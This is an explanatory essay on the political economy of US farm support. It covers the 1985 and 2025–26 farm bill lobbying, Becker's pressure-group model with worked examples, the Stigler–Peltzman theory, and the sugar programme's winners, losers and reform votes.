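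Corn shows the difference, because about half of the American crop went into animal feed in 2006–07. Suppose the government limits corn planting, and the higher price costs buyers an extra $1 billion. Growers receive that money but lose $600 million in profit on the corn they don't plant, so they come out $400 million ahead, and a corn association would favour the limit. If livestock farmers buy half the corn, they pay $500 million of the extra. An organisation that represented both groups would leave its members $100 million worse off overall if it lobbied successfully for the limit.

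Whether a general farm organisation would refuse to back the planting limit depends on how it makes decisions. If corn growers hold most of the votes at its annual meeting, they can still commit it to the limit. If the two sides are evenly matched, it may take no position, which helps neither of them.

### The farm bill of 1985

The Food Security Act of 1985 is a good test of these ideas because most farm organisations, like most agricultural economists, at first opposed simply extending the existing programmes. The political scientist William Browne, in *Lobbyists, Private Interests and the 1985 Farm Bill*, described how the organisations came to defend much of what they had criticised. For his 1988 book, *Private Interests, Public Policy, and American Agriculture*, he interviewed lobbyists, executives and activists at length during and just after the debates. Interviews are good evidence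 of what lobbyists wanted but weaker evidence of who changed the outcome, and Browne warned that even legislators often can't tell whose influence moved them.

The Farm Bureau tried to act as the encompassing organisation. It met several commodity groups to work out a joint proposal, and all of them except dairy reached a shaky agreement on basic price supports. The Bureau had to give up much of its free-market position to get this agreement, partly because many of its own members had joined the farm protests of the time. Some state bureaus were lobbying on their own. The proposal had trouble finding a sponsor in Congress and then disappeared among the many other bills.

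The National Farmers Union was no more united. It publicly supported the compulsory production limits that protesters and its liberal allies wanted, while lobbying for the changes to existing programmes that it preferred.

The commodity associations had done less to prepare but knew what they wanted. Each negotiated changes to its own programme and left other programmes alone unless it saw a way to divert their benefits. Wheat growers allied with corn growers, and sugar producers with dairy farmers, but only over specific provisions. Pork producers asked for a checkoff, and cattle producers soon wanted one too. Sunflower growers won direct payments in the Senate. Browne found that these groups were very good at shaping single provisions but almost incapable of changing overall policy.

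Livestock producers' interests conflicted with those of crop and dairy farmers. Grain programmes raised the cost of chicken feed, and dairy programmes had sent milk cows to slaughter, where their meat competed with that of beef cattle. The chicken and cattle associations therefore favoured free trade, except in chicken and beef.

The final act eased this conflict at the taxpayer's expense. It cut loan rates, the prices at which the government lends against a stored crop, which tend to act as a floor under the market. It also kept deficiency payments, which make up the difference between the market price and a higher target price. For example, if the target price for corn is $3 a bushel and the market price falls from $2.50 to $2, the payment rises from 50 cents to $1. The grower still receives $3, the livestock farmer buys feed for 50 cents less, and the government pays the extra 50 cents.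 Browne concluded that only "massive expenditures" could hold the act together.

The protesters helped the commodity associations win this. Browne doubted that growers would have kept such large payments without them, since they had staged at least isolated demonstrations in nearly two thirds of the states and put farm foreclosures on the television news. But the protesters had few people in Washington who could negotiate the details, so the commodity associations decided much of what the public pressure achieved.

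### Lobbying without a broker

Salisbury, Heinz and colleagues (1987), in *Who Works with Whom?*, surveyed 806 representatives of organisations in agriculture, energy, health and labour policy, and interviewed 301 government officials in the same fields. They measured who allied with whom and who opposed whom, and compared broad organisations with specialised ones such as commodity groups.

The American Bar Foundation team's book, *The Hollow Core*, is named for its main finding, that the networks had no central players who brokered deals among competing interests. About 80 percent of the representatives worked for the interest groups themselves rather than for lobbying firms, according to *Data, Data, Data, Drowning in Data* (1996), a review essay on the team's methods. This helps explain the lack of brokers, since a lobbyist employed by the corn growers isn't there to settle disputes between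 two other groups.

John Heinz, one of the team, stressed that the finding concerned lobbyists, not decision-makers. An earlier study of health and energy policy included government bodies in its network and found mostly government bodies at the centre. In farm policy, the agriculture committees of Congress could hold that central position. They were divided into subcommittees by commodity, which gave each association its own one to approach.

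Bonnen, Browne and Schweikhardt (1996) argued in *Further observations on the changing nature of National Agricultural Policy decision processes*, which covers 1946 to 1995, that farm policy had become so open to outside interests that nobody could make it coherent. The aim became to pass a bill that gave something to as many groups as possible. *The role of special interest groups in agricultural policy*, a thesis on the 1995 farm bill, profiled 80 such groups.

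Legislators did not need much persuading to help farmers. In *Farmers and the U.S. Congress*, Browne and Paik (1994) interviewed members or staff in 112 congressional offices, most of them outside the agriculture committees, and asked which farm and food issues each office had started work on and spent a lot of time on. Far more legislators than they expected sought favours for farmers who were a small minority in their districts. The offices explained that vocal minorities matter at election time and that it was easy to make small adjustments to the many existing programmes. Separate programmes for each crop give legislators many more things to adjust than a single payment to all farmers would, so fragmentation helps farmers in this respect.

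Specialisation also leaves gaps. Browne concluded that interest groups had no influence on a surprising number of farm issues because the groups ignored those issues. Some of the people Wilcox and Carpenter interviewed in 2007 and 2008 worried about competition among crops for land, and the challenge interviewees named most often was that agriculture as a whole was losing its voice. Several organisations had merged or tried to speak more broadly.

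### Farm bill negotiations in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Congress put the main crop provisions into a much larger tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, instead of waiting for a new farm bill. The law raised the reference price of soybeans from $8.40 to $10 a bushel, wheat from $5.50 to $6.35, and corn from $3.70 to $4.10. It also raised the reference prices of rice, cotton and peanuts. The Farm Bureau and the main crop associations had all asked for higher reference prices.

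The crop associations could agree because none had to give up money for another. The law added roughly $66 billion to farm spending over ten years and cut food aid by nearly three times as much. Livestock producers also had little to object to, since payments based on reference prices, much like the deficiency payments of 1985, come from the government and don't raise the price of feed.

Pork has been more divisive. California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even if the farm is in another state. The National Pork Producers Council has asked Congress to override such state laws, and the House Agriculture Committee included a provision to do so in its 2026 farm bill. Some hog farmers opposed it because they had already rebuilt their barns to meet the California standard and would lose their advantage in that market if everyone else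 could sell there too.

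## Becker's model of competition between pressure groups

The pork dispute sets some farmers against others, but most farm programmes also have opponents outside farming, among the people who pay for them. A lobby's success depends partly on how hard those people push back. Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, modelled both sides together. Olson had asked whether a group would act at all, while Becker assumed that groups do act, with varying degrees of free riding, and asked how much each would spend when the other was spending too. He and Casey Mulligan restated the model in a chapter of Hall and Khoo's *Essays on Government Growth* (2021), published after Becker's death.

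### Two groups and one budget

Becker divided the population into people who receive a subsidy and people who pay for it. If 20,000 farmers in a country of one million people each receive $5,000, the budget has to balance, so the other 980,000 people pay a total of $100 million, or about $102 each.

The tax costs those people more than $102, because some of them avoid part of it by, for example, working fewer hours. The subsidy is worth less than $5,000 to a farmer, who has to spend money on extra fuel and fertiliser to collect all of it. Both losses are deadweight loss, and Becker assumed that each extra dollar of tax or subsidy adds more of it than the dollar before.

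Suppose the waste on the last dollar of tax equals the tax per person divided by $10,000, and the waste on the last dollar of subsidy equals the subsidy per farmer divided by $20,000. At a tax of $102 per person, the last dollar costs a taxpayer about $1.01. At a subsidy of $5,000 per farmer, the last dollar is worth 75 cents to a farmer.

### Pressure, influence and best replies

Each group spends money on lobbying legislators and persuading voters, and this spending produces what Becker called pressure. Free riding makes pressure more expensive, because a group that has trouble collecting from its members must spend more to get the same result. Becker therefore treated each group as a single decision-maker, with some groups more handicapped by free riding than others, whereas Olson analyzed each member's decision to pay.

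The influence function is the rule that turns the two groups' pressure into a tax and a subsidy. More pressure from farmers raises the subsidy, more from taxpayers lowers it, and each extra dollar of pressure achieves less than the one before. Suppose farmers who spend *B* million dollars add 20√*B* million to the total subsidy *T*, while taxpayers who spend *A* million take 10√*A* million off it:

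*T* = 20√*B* − 10√*A*

Suppose farmers gain $20 million from the first $1 million they spend on lobbying, but have to spend a total of $4 million to gain $40 million. Taxpayers gain half as much as farmers for the same spending, perhaps because more of them free ride.

Each group chooses its spending while taking the other's as given. Farmers stop when another million dollars of lobbying adds only a million to what the subsidy is worth to them. That extra million raises the subsidy by 10/√*B* million, of which farmers lose a fraction *u* to waste. Taxpayers save 5/√*A* million in tax by spending another million, plus the waste *v* on each of those dollars. The best replies are therefore

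√*B* = 10(1 − *u*)  and  √*A* = 5(1 + *v*)

Putting these into the influence function gives

*T* = 200(1 − *u*) − 50(1 + *v*)

The numbers 200 and 50 are the two groups' lobbying strengths, meaning how many millions each would add to the subsidy or take off it if nothing went to waste. Because *u* and *v* depend on *T*, the equation has one solution, a subsidy of about $99.7 million. Farmers spend $56.4 million to get it, and taxpayers spend $25.5 million to keep it from being larger. Neither group could do better by changing only its own spending, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

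### What decides the size of the subsidy

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Total subsidy | Per farmer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $99.7 million | $4,980 |
| Farmers' strength rises from 200 to 240 | $118.4 million | $5,920 |
| Both groups' strengths rise by 40 | $93.2 million | $4,660 |
| Waste on the farm side doubles | $74.8 million | $3,740 |
| Only 20,000 taxpayers share the bill | $85.7 million | $4,290 |

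In Becker's model, farmers get larger subsidies when they become better at lobbying, but not if taxpayers improve equally. A farm organisation with many free riders can therefore still win subsidies if its opponents are worse at controlling free riding.

When both groups gain the same amount of political strength, farmers lose a little. A dollar off the subsidy saves taxpayers $1.01, while a dollar added to it is worth about 75 cents to farmers, so the same strength does more for taxpayers. In Becker's model, subsidised groups therefore start at a disadvantage and need extra strength to overcome it.

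Doubling the waste on the farm side cuts the subsidy by a quarter, because farmers spend less to win a subsidy when each dollar of it is worth less to them. The waste depends largely on how easily producers can expand output. In *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium*, Bullock (2008) calculated that a subsidy that makes producers $60 better off wastes $20 when output rises 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, and $38.25 when output rises 3.2 percent. When he added Becker's contest between groups, producers whose output responded more to price received a smaller transfer.

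Bullock thought this might help explain why governments support farm prices more often than industrial ones. Land limits how much wheat a country can grow, whereas a guaranteed high price for pencils would lead manufacturers to make far more pencils than people want.

By the same reasoning, competition favours less wasteful methods of transfer. If a government replaces a subsidy with one that wastes half as much (a move from the table's fourth row to its first), farmers collect a third more. But the tax per person rises from $76 to $102, because farmers now lobby harder. Taxpayers who foresee this have a reason to prefer the more wasteful method.

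Some policies produce more than they cost. If a dollar of tax pays for research that is worth $1.50 to farmers, they will lobby hard for it, and they can win without being much stronger than the taxpayers. Becker used this to reconcile the view that government corrects market failures with the view that it favours the powerful, since in his model competition between pressure groups leads to both.

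A group can win a subsidy and still spend more on lobbying than it gains. In Bullock's simulation of a farm subsidy, farmers gained $34.55 and spent $50.15 on politics, while consumers and taxpayers lost $41.93 and spent another $41.27 resisting. Both sides would have been better off if nobody had lobbied, but if only the farmers had stopped, they would have ended up paying a tax. Bullock chose the figures to show how the model works rather than estimating them from data. Still, the example is a reason for caution in reading any of the four measures of farm power as profit, since none of them subtracts what farmers spent.

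### Spreading the cost

Becker also concluded that successful groups tend to be small compared with the groups that pay for their subsidies. Olson would have expected small groups to do well because they organise more easily. Becker gave another reason, which would hold even if all groups could organise equally easily.

Keep the country of one million people and the $5,000 per farmer, and compare two sizes of farm population.

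| | 400,000 farmers | 20,000 farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Total subsidy | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Tax on each other person | $3,333 | $102 |
| Deadweight loss for each other person | $556 | 52 cents |
| Waste on the last dollar of tax | 33 cents | 1 cent |

Deadweight loss rises roughly with the square of a tax. The tax per person is about 33 times smaller in the second country, so the loss per person is about a thousand times smaller. For each dollar cut from the subsidy, taxpayers save $1.33 in the first country and $1.01 in the second. The small farm group in the second country therefore faces weaker opposition, even if the larger group is just as good at collecting dues.

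Becker's argument differs from the familiar one that nobody will bother to protest over $102. His taxpayers act as a group, and $100 million is as much money to a group of 980,000 as to a group of 20,000. If each taxpayer ignores a loss of $102 because fighting it would take a day's work, as in Levine's account, then taxpayers are bad at producing pressure. In the example, that would lower their strength below 50 but leave the waste on each dollar unchanged. Lower waste and weaker pressure from taxpayers may both help farmers, but in Becker's argument only the lower waste comes from spreading the cost.

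The thousandfold fall also depends on farm support being the only tax. If everyone already pays $3,000 in other taxes, and the last of those dollars wastes 30 cents, the farm tax adds a loss per person of about $1,556 with 400,000 farmers and $31 with 20,000, a fiftyfold difference. The waste per dollar of farm support falls from 47 cents to about 31 cents and cannot fall below 30, however many people share the cost.

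Cost-spreading also does not give a small group a larger total subsidy. With the same lobbying strengths as before, 400,000 farmers would win $145 million, or $363 each, while 20,000 farmers would win $99.7 million, or $4,980 each. The larger group's total is higher because a subsidy wastes less when more farmers share it.

This comparison is weaker for real farm populations, because the farmers who stayed took over much of the land of those who left. Suppose 20,000 farmers work the same land that 400,000 used to, so that a given total subsidy wastes no more on the farm side than before. They would win $145.6 million, or about $7,280 each. Each farmer would get twenty times as much as before, but the 380,000 additional taxpayers would add less than half a million dollars to the total. If both groups' strengths were twenty times greater, so that each non-farmer paid around $3,000 before the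 farm population shrank, the additional taxpayers would raise the total by about 4 percent.

With this influence function, cost-spreading helps explain how a shrinking group could keep its total transfer, but it does much less to explain why that total would grow. Other influence functions would give different figures.

### Stigler and Peltzman

Becker's model followed work by two other Chicago economists. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit, a claim that Coglianese credits with changing how economists analyse regulation. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, described politics in Stigler's theory as an auction in which the highest bidder wins the right to tax everyone else. The winner is usually a compact group, because large groups are harder to organise and most voters lose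 too little to spend time learning about the policy.

Sam Peltzman added a politician who wants the largest possible majority. Suppose *n* of the *N* voters benefit from a transfer. If each of them supports the politician with probability *f*, and each of the others opposes him with probability *h*, his majority is

*M* = *nf* − (*N* − *n*)*h*

A bigger transfer raises the winners' support, *f*, but also the losers' opposition, *h*, because the losers pay more. The politician increases the transfer until the next dollar would lose as many votes as it wins. This happens before the transfer reaches the winners' preferred amount, so even a group that receives all the benefits gets less than it would from running a perfect cartel.

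Peltzman also showed that the politician can serve more than one interest. If some consumers react more strongly to a higher price than others, he can set a lower price for them and a higher one for the rest. He may even tax some producers while helping most of them.

Peltzman's and Becker's models differ on what happens when farmers leave the land. In Peltzman's, a fall from 400,000 farmers to 20,000 removes 380,000 possible supporters, though each remaining farmer can receive more and so has a stronger reason to vote for the politician. In Becker's, the fall matters only if it changes the pressure the groups produce or the waste on each dollar transferred. His politicians have no aims of their own, and Bullock likened the government in the model to a machine. Stigler's politicians, by contrast, are self-interested maximisers like everyone else, according to Peltzman (1989) in *The Economic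 Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*.

### What the model leaves out

The results of Becker's model depend mostly on the influence function, which he assumed rather than explained. In their chapter, Becker and Mulligan said they were bypassing how governments reach decisions and using one function to represent the end result of elections, legislation and executive action. This keeps the model simple enough to solve but leaves unexplained why a given amount of pressure should produce a given subsidy.

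This makes the model too easy to fit to events after the fact. If a country's farm subsidy rises from $99.7 million to $118.4 million, one can always say that the farmers' strength rose from 200 to 240. That explains nothing unless somebody has measured their strength independently, for example by the share of growers who pay dues or by what the lobby gets for its money.

The model also leaves out voting. A farmer in a safe seat counts for as much as one in a marginal seat, and elections can matter only by changing the influence function. Bellemare and Carnes, by contrast, found that electoral incentives explained much of the support for farm protection in Congress. According to Wikisum's *A theory of competition among pressure groups for political influence*, a set of student notes on the article, Becker did allow the relative sizes of the two groups to affect influence. Votes could enter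 the model that way, but it has no account of elections, so it can't be used to determine how much they would count.

The influence function may also depend on how the government makes the transfer. Suppose a price support wastes 30 cents of each dollar and a cheque wastes 10, but voters resist the cheque so much more that the same lobbying wins only half as many dollars. Farmers who could win $100 million through the price support, worth $70 million to them, would get only $50 million in cheques, worth $45 million, so they would choose the price support. In that case competition no longer favours the less wasteful method, which weakens the model as an account of farm policy, where governments often use wasteful methods.

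The chapter in Hall and Khoo goes some way towards this by giving taxes and regulation separate influence functions. If groups can aim their pressure at one or the other, a more efficient tax system leads to more taxes and spending but leaves regulation unchanged. Farmers could then win larger payments without losing a planting limit, because groups compete over each separately. If pressure spills over from one to the other, a more efficient tax system can also increase regulation.

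The model also simplifies by assuming only two groups. Livestock farmers receive some farm support and pay for some of it through the price of feed, and food manufacturers may be as few and as well funded as the growers they oppose.

### Evidence that could refute it

The most direct test would be to measure the lobbying strength of farmers and of their opponents separately, and see whether farmers with a greater lead get larger transfers. If they don't, either the influence function is wrong or a lobby's spending matters little. A second test would compare crops whose growers are equally well organised. Supporting crops that growers can easily expand wastes more than supporting crops tied to scarce land, so it would count against the model if both got the same support.

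Some evidence on waste comes from outside farming. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, found that countries with broad, fairly flat taxes had larger governments in 1973–90. Such taxes waste less per dollar raised, so the model predicts that taxpayers will resist them less. The same pattern might arise if governments that already planned to spend more chose efficient taxes. Becker and Mulligan looked at wartime spending and oil shocks, among other things, and concluded that spending was not driving the choice of taxes.

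Becker's model did less well in a test of whether groups respond to each other's pressure, as the model generally implies they will. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando studied pressure for and against adding species to the American endangered list. The groups responded to the costs and benefits at stake, but Ando found no support for the idea that pressure from one side changed how much the other applied.

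Still, the model sometimes predicts only a small reaction. In the farm example, raising farmers' strength from 200 to 240 increases taxpayers' spending only from $25.5 million to $25.6 million, because the waste on their last dollar hardly changes. Doubling taxpayers' strength would have a larger effect, raising farmers' spending from $56.4 million to $69.6 million. Researchers could easily miss the first reaction in lobbying data but should be able to see the second.

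Cost-spreading is harder to test because the number of people who pay rarely changes without something else changing too. When Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973, its farmers gained access to a budget that taxpayers in eight other countries also supported. The model predicts more support for British farmers, but the same treaty moved most price decisions to Brussels, which also changed the influence function. Krueger (1996) noted more broadly that rich countries, where farmers are few, usually subsidise them, while poor countries, where farmers are the majority, usually tax them heavily. Cost-spreading would produce that pattern, but people in rich countries also spend less of their income on food, which gives them less reason to resist high prices regardless of the number of farmers.

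## Organised opponents of farm programmes: food manufacturers, exporters and taxpayer groups

Becker's model treats everyone who pays for a subsidy as one group, but some payers lose far more than others. The American sugar programme costs the average consumer about $3 to $10 a year. A candy maker that buys 50 million pounds of sugar and pays an extra 15 cents a pound because of the programme loses $7.5 million. No consumer has a reason to fight over $10, so consumers stay a latent group in Olson's sense. The candy maker could hire a lobbyist and still gain far more than it spent if the lobbyist succeeded. Candy, baking and soft drink companies do lobby against the programme, but they have mostly lost.

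### How the programme raises the price

Under the programme, which took its present form in 1981, USDA lends money to the processors that turn cane and beets into sugar and takes the sugar as collateral. At the current loan rate of 32.77 cents a pound for refined beet sugar, a processor that pledges a million pounds can borrow $327,700. If the market price is 40 cents, the processor sells the sugar and repays the loan. If the price falls to 28 cents, it can hand the sugar to the government and keep the money. Processors therefore have little reason to sell below the loan rate, which acts as a price floor.

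Since 2002 the law has required USDA to avoid taking over sugar this way where it can, so that the programme costs the government nothing. USDA therefore limits supply to keep the market price above the floor. Marketing allotments cap how much sugar each processor may sell for food in the United States, and together they must cover at least 85 percent of expected consumption. American producers usually supply only about 75 percent, according to The Fence Post's *Sugar industry wins higher support prices, but faces other problems*, so import limits are probably the main thing keeping the price up.

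Exporting countries can send the United States a fixed quantity of raw sugar at a tariff of about two thirds of a cent a pound, beyond which the tariff is 15.36 cents. Mexico, which supplies nearly half of American sugar imports, agreed in 2014 to minimum prices and yearly limits. Gardner (1986), in *Farm Commodity Programs as Income Transfers*, pointed out that the United States gives the quotas away to exporting countries, whose sellers collect the high American price. He valued this benefit at several hundred million dollars a year. It gives some foreign producers a reason to like the programme too.

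### Who gains and who pays

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed research on the US sugar programme in *Sugar Program* (2023). Producers gain an estimated $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year, while sugar users lose $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The net loss to the American economy is $780 million to $1.6 billion, but part of this goes to foreign quota holders and so is not deadweight loss.

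GAO counted about 14,000 sugar farms in 2022, though USDA's method counts a farmer who rents from three landlords on shares as three farms. The average gain is $100,000 to $190,000 a farm. The largest 1 percent, about 140 farms, planted a quarter of the acreage. If the gains follow acreage, these farms receive an average of $2.5 million to $4.8 million a year, enough to make lobbying worthwhile even if nobody else pays. Growers can also act through the processors, only 13 of which had marketing allocations in 2022. At least 11 of those were either cooperatives or owned by families or companies that also own sugar farms.

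The growers' lobby, the American Sugar Alliance, disputes GAO's conclusions. It argues that the programme protects buyers from an unstable world market and has cost taxpayers nothing over the past ten years. Growers also say that foreign subsidies push the world price down, so it is a poor guide to what sugar would cost without the programme. GAO agreed that the world price would probably rise if the United States bought more sugar abroad. But the studies GAO reviewed modelled the programme's effects rather than simply comparing the two prices. The studies' main weakness is their age, since one dates from 2000 and another from 2002.

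Growers also argue, according to an opinion piece in The Hill, that greedy food companies are to blame for high food prices. If so, cheaper sugar would mostly raise company profits. GAO estimated in 2000 that consumers bear 42 to 97 percent of the cost, depending on how much manufacturers pass on. The growers' argument concerns how manufacturers and consumers share the loss, and has little bearing on its size.

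### The votes on reform

Manufacturers' groups include the Sweetener Users Association and the Coalition for Sugar Reform, which was active in the farm bill debates of 2012 and 2013. They came close to winning in those years. According to Wallbank and Bjerga's *Sugar Subsidy Remains in Senate Farm Bill*, snack and drink companies backed the 2012 plan to phase out the sugar programme, which the Senate killed by 50 votes to 46. House votes on sugar are recorded in the House Agriculture Committee's *Roll Call #2*, The Hagstrom Report's *House rejects sugar amendment; approves payment limits* (2013), Agri-Pulse's *House rejects motions on sugar policy, permanent law, SNAP* (2013) and the House Democratic Cloakroom's *Thursday, May 17, 2018 Daily Floor Review* (2018).

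| Vote | Proposal | For reform | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, June 2012 | Phase out the programme | 46 | 50 |
| House Agriculture Committee, 2012 farm bill | Loosen supply limits and remove higher support prices | 10 | 36 |
| House, June 2013 | Amendment by Joseph Pitts to cut back the programme | 206 | 221 |
| House, October 2013 | Non-binding call to let USDA raise import quotas all year | 192 | 212 |
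| House, May 2018 | End marketing allotments and cut loan rates | 137 | 278 |

Reform would have passed the House in June 2013 if eight members had switched sides, but only a third of the House voted for it in 2018. Republican support also fell. About 60 percent of voting Republicans backed reform in October 2013, while the Cato Institute's *Swamp Wins Again* reports 96 Republicans in favour and 132 against in 2018. The proposals differed, so the comparison is rough.

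The sugar programme's supporters were much stronger in the committee that writes farm bills, where reform got 22 percent of the vote, than on the House floor. Collin Peterson of Minnesota, the committee's senior Democrat in 2018, represented the country's biggest sugar district, according to Red River Farm Network's *Sugar reform amendment fails by a wide margin* (2018).

In 2025 the users' association changed course and supported an increase in the loan rates. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised the raw cane rate from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound and the refined beet rate from about 25.4 to 32.77 cents, which USDA called the first meaningful increase in 40 years. Randy Green, a consultant to the users, cited growers' rising costs and said that food companies prefer domestic sugar. A higher floor also costs buyers nothing as long as the market price stays above it, although Green warned that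 forfeitures had become more likely. The House version of the law also addressed the users' complaint about late supplies by requiring USDA to reassign unused import quotas by March 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1)*.

In February 2026, USDA promised sugar growers $150 million in one-time payments, plus $89.1 million in disaster aid for beet growers (*Trump administration announces assistance for sugar farmers impacted by unfair market disruptions*, 2026). This spending weakens the claim that supporting sugar costs taxpayers nothing. In July, growers were seeking a federal investigation of foreign sugar subsidies, with the backing of more than 100 representatives, according to Free Times' *Sugar Producers Push for Trade Policy Overhaul at International Symposium* (2026).

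### Why the manufacturers have mostly lost

Food manufacturers are far better organised than consumers, but most of them have less at stake in reform than growers do. Even in candy and chocolate, where sugar matters most, it makes up only 9 to 10 percent of the cost of materials. American competitors all pay the high sugar price, so each can raise its own prices without losing many customers to the others. A beet grower whose crop price falls by a sixth can't pass the loss on to anyone.

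Many soft drink makers use high-fructose corn syrup instead of sugar. Gardner estimated that the syrup cost 8 to 16 cents a pound to make in the mid-1980s, when sugar cost 3 cents on the world market and 21 cents in New York. The syrup could compete only because of the sugar programme. In 1993 GAO found that the programme mainly benefited American sugar producers and the syrup's manufacturers. Sugar growers therefore have allies in the large food companies that make the syrup, and the soft drink makers that buy it care less about sugar than candy makers do.

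Manufacturers can also move abroad, as some confectioners have done by shifting production to Mexico or Canada, where sugar is cheaper, instead of expanding American plants. A company that has moved has little reason to pay for a lobby in Washington, so the sugar programme's most determined opponents may be the first to stop lobbying against it.

Both sides talk about jobs, but growers can point to theirs more easily. Senator John Hoeven (2013) of North Dakota credited the sugar industry with 142,000 jobs in 22 states. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that the programme reduces food manufacturing employment by about 18,500. Beet workers and their senators know that beet jobs depend on the programme. Most of the missing candy jobs were never held by anyone, because the factory was never built or grew more slowly.

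Opponents of supply limits did better with milk than with sugar. In the June 2013 farm bill debate, the House voted 291 to 135 to remove a proposed scheme for holding back milk production, according to Agri-Pulse's *House rejects five-year farm bill, future now unclear*. Independent dairy processors had campaigned against it, whereas growers own most of the sugar processors. The scheme was also new, so farmers had not yet planned around it or bought land or equipment at prices that depended on it.

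### When processors want farm support

Food companies can also gain from farm support. Alston, Carter and Wohlgenant (1989), in *Who Determines Farm Programs*, argued that agribusiness (the firms that supply farmers or process and trade their crops) acts as a third lobby alongside farmers and taxpayers. These firms are few and easy to organise. When they ally with farmers, they provide lobbyists, while farmers provide votes and public sympathy.

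In their model, a higher farm price affects processors in two ways. The final product costs more, so they sell less of it, and they use less of the farm product and more processing per unit. Processors gain if the second effect is larger. In the simple version, this happens when the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily they replace the farm product with their own inputs, is greater than the elasticity of demand for the final product.

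For cigarettes, Alston and his co-authors put the elasticity of substitution between American tobacco and processing at 2.0 and the price elasticity of demand at 0.4. Suppose American tobacco makes up a tenth of the cost of a cigarette and its price rises 10 percent. Cigarettes then cost 1 percent more, and sales fall 0.4 percent. But substitution raises demand for processing by 2 percent, which outweighs the lost sales, so manufacturers gain from limits on tobacco growing.

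Grain merchants are in the opposite position. They can hardly replace wheat with anything else, and much of the crop goes to foreign buyers who can shop elsewhere. They earn money on volume, so a subsidy that keeps farmers planting costs them nothing, while a planting limit cuts their income. A merchant who makes 10 cents a bushel loses $10 million if a limit takes 100 million bushels off the market.

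In 1983 the government gave farmers surplus crops in return for idling land, and they idled 77 million acres, about a fifth of the country's cropland. Gardner reported that input suppliers and marketing firms lost business and livestock producers paid more for feed. After that, many in these groups lobbied against large planting limits in the run-up to the 1985 farm bill. Congress rejected compulsory limits, and the lower loan rates in the final act gave merchants more grain at lower prices. Gardner expected the annual federal cost to rise from about $12 billion to $20 billion.

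The outcome fits the third-lobby theory, but it also fits Browne's account, in which Congress was trying to satisfy grain and livestock farmers at once. Alston and his co-authors showed which firms stood to gain from each policy but did not measure what those firms did to secure that policy. They were also often unsure whether a programme raised output.

Their analysis of sugar has held up less well. They thought that consumers were the only clear losers and that confectioners might even gain by using less sugar and more processing, but one study in GAO's review estimated that the sugar programme cuts chocolate and confectionery production by 34 percent. Their figures also imply that dairy processors should welcome a higher milk price, yet processors fought the 2013 supply scheme. The United States exported much more dairy by then, and because foreign buyers are more sensitive to price, higher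 milk prices may have started to hurt processors.

### Exporters and the threat of retaliation

Farm support can also hurt exporters in unrelated industries if a foreign government retaliates with tariffs. Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies at the World Trade Organization in 2002 and won. In 2010 it published a list of American goods, including cars, that it planned to raise tariffs on. This gave American carmakers a reason to oppose the cotton subsidies.

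In response to the threat, Washington agreed to pay about $147 million a year to a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while continuing American subsidies, so taxpayers paid for both. It settled the dispute in 2014 with a final $300 million. The 2014 farm bill left cotton out of the main crop programmes, but Congress brought it back in 2018 under the name "seed cotton". Exporters tend to lose interest in farm policy once the threat ends, while cotton growers follow it every year.

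Sugar could produce the same conflict. If the growers' 2026 complaint leads to new tariffs, the countries affected may retaliate against American exports. Corn growers and syrup makers would have mixed feelings, because they benefit from high sugar prices at home but also sell abroad.

### Taxpayer and environmental groups

Taxpayer groups face the same problem as consumers, that each person has little at stake, and with sugar the stake is even smaller. According to Heritage Action's *"YES" on the Toomey-Shaheen Sugar Amendment* (2013), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Senate reform amendment would save $82 million over ten years, or about two and a half cents a year for each American. Heritage Action, a conservative pressure group, still told senators that it would count the vote in its ratings. Its supporters presumably care about the principle, since each of them would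 save so little.

Publishing farm payments is an easy way to create opposition to them. The Environmental Working Group, an American environmental organisation, obtained USDA's payment records and put them online in the early 2000s, so anyone could look up what a named farm had received. Journalists no longer had to collect the data, and large payments to rich recipients made good stories. In 2010, the European Union's Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, the rules for publishing individual farmers' names. The Union later brought back a narrower version.

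These lists favour limits on payments to each farmer. On the day it rejected sugar reform in June 2013, the House voted 230 to 194 to lower the maximum that one farmer could collect. The 2014 law set a limit of $125,000 a person but dropped some of the tighter rules that the House had approved. In 2025 Congress raised the limit to $155,000 and tied it to inflation. According to the American Farm Bureau Federation, farmers who earn at least 75 percent of their income from farming and related work may also be exempt from the income test. The law also eased the terms for farms organised as companies. A farm with four owners who each count separately can collect up to $620,000.

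A limit on payments does not curb support for sugar growers, because they receive most of it through the price of sugar. By the estimate above, one of the 140 largest sugar farms gains at least 16 times the new limit each year, and little of that would appear in a list of payments.

Environmental and health groups had a larger success in April 2026, when the House voted 280 to 142 to remove a provision protecting pesticide makers from lawsuits from its farm bill, according to Common Dreams' *Despite Defeat of Pesticide Liability Shield* (2026). Fear of cancer gives people a stronger reason to call their representative than a few dollars spent on sugar. Like the milk scheme, the protections were also only a proposal, so the groups just had to block them. The Senate had not settled its own version by August, when its agriculture committee rejected a farm bill in a dispute over food stamps,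 according to Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026).

### Opposition and waste

Becker's model predicts that the people who pay for a transfer resist it more when it is more wasteful. Dairy policy in the 1980s seems to fit. Federal purchases of surplus dairy products rose from $1 billion in 1979 to $2.6 billion in 1983, and Gardner wrote that the programme's costs had come to outweigh dairy farmers' influence. The government cut the support price from $13.10 to $11.60 per hundred pounds. But much of the cost was visible in the budget, so we can't tell from this case whether waste or spending provoked the cut.

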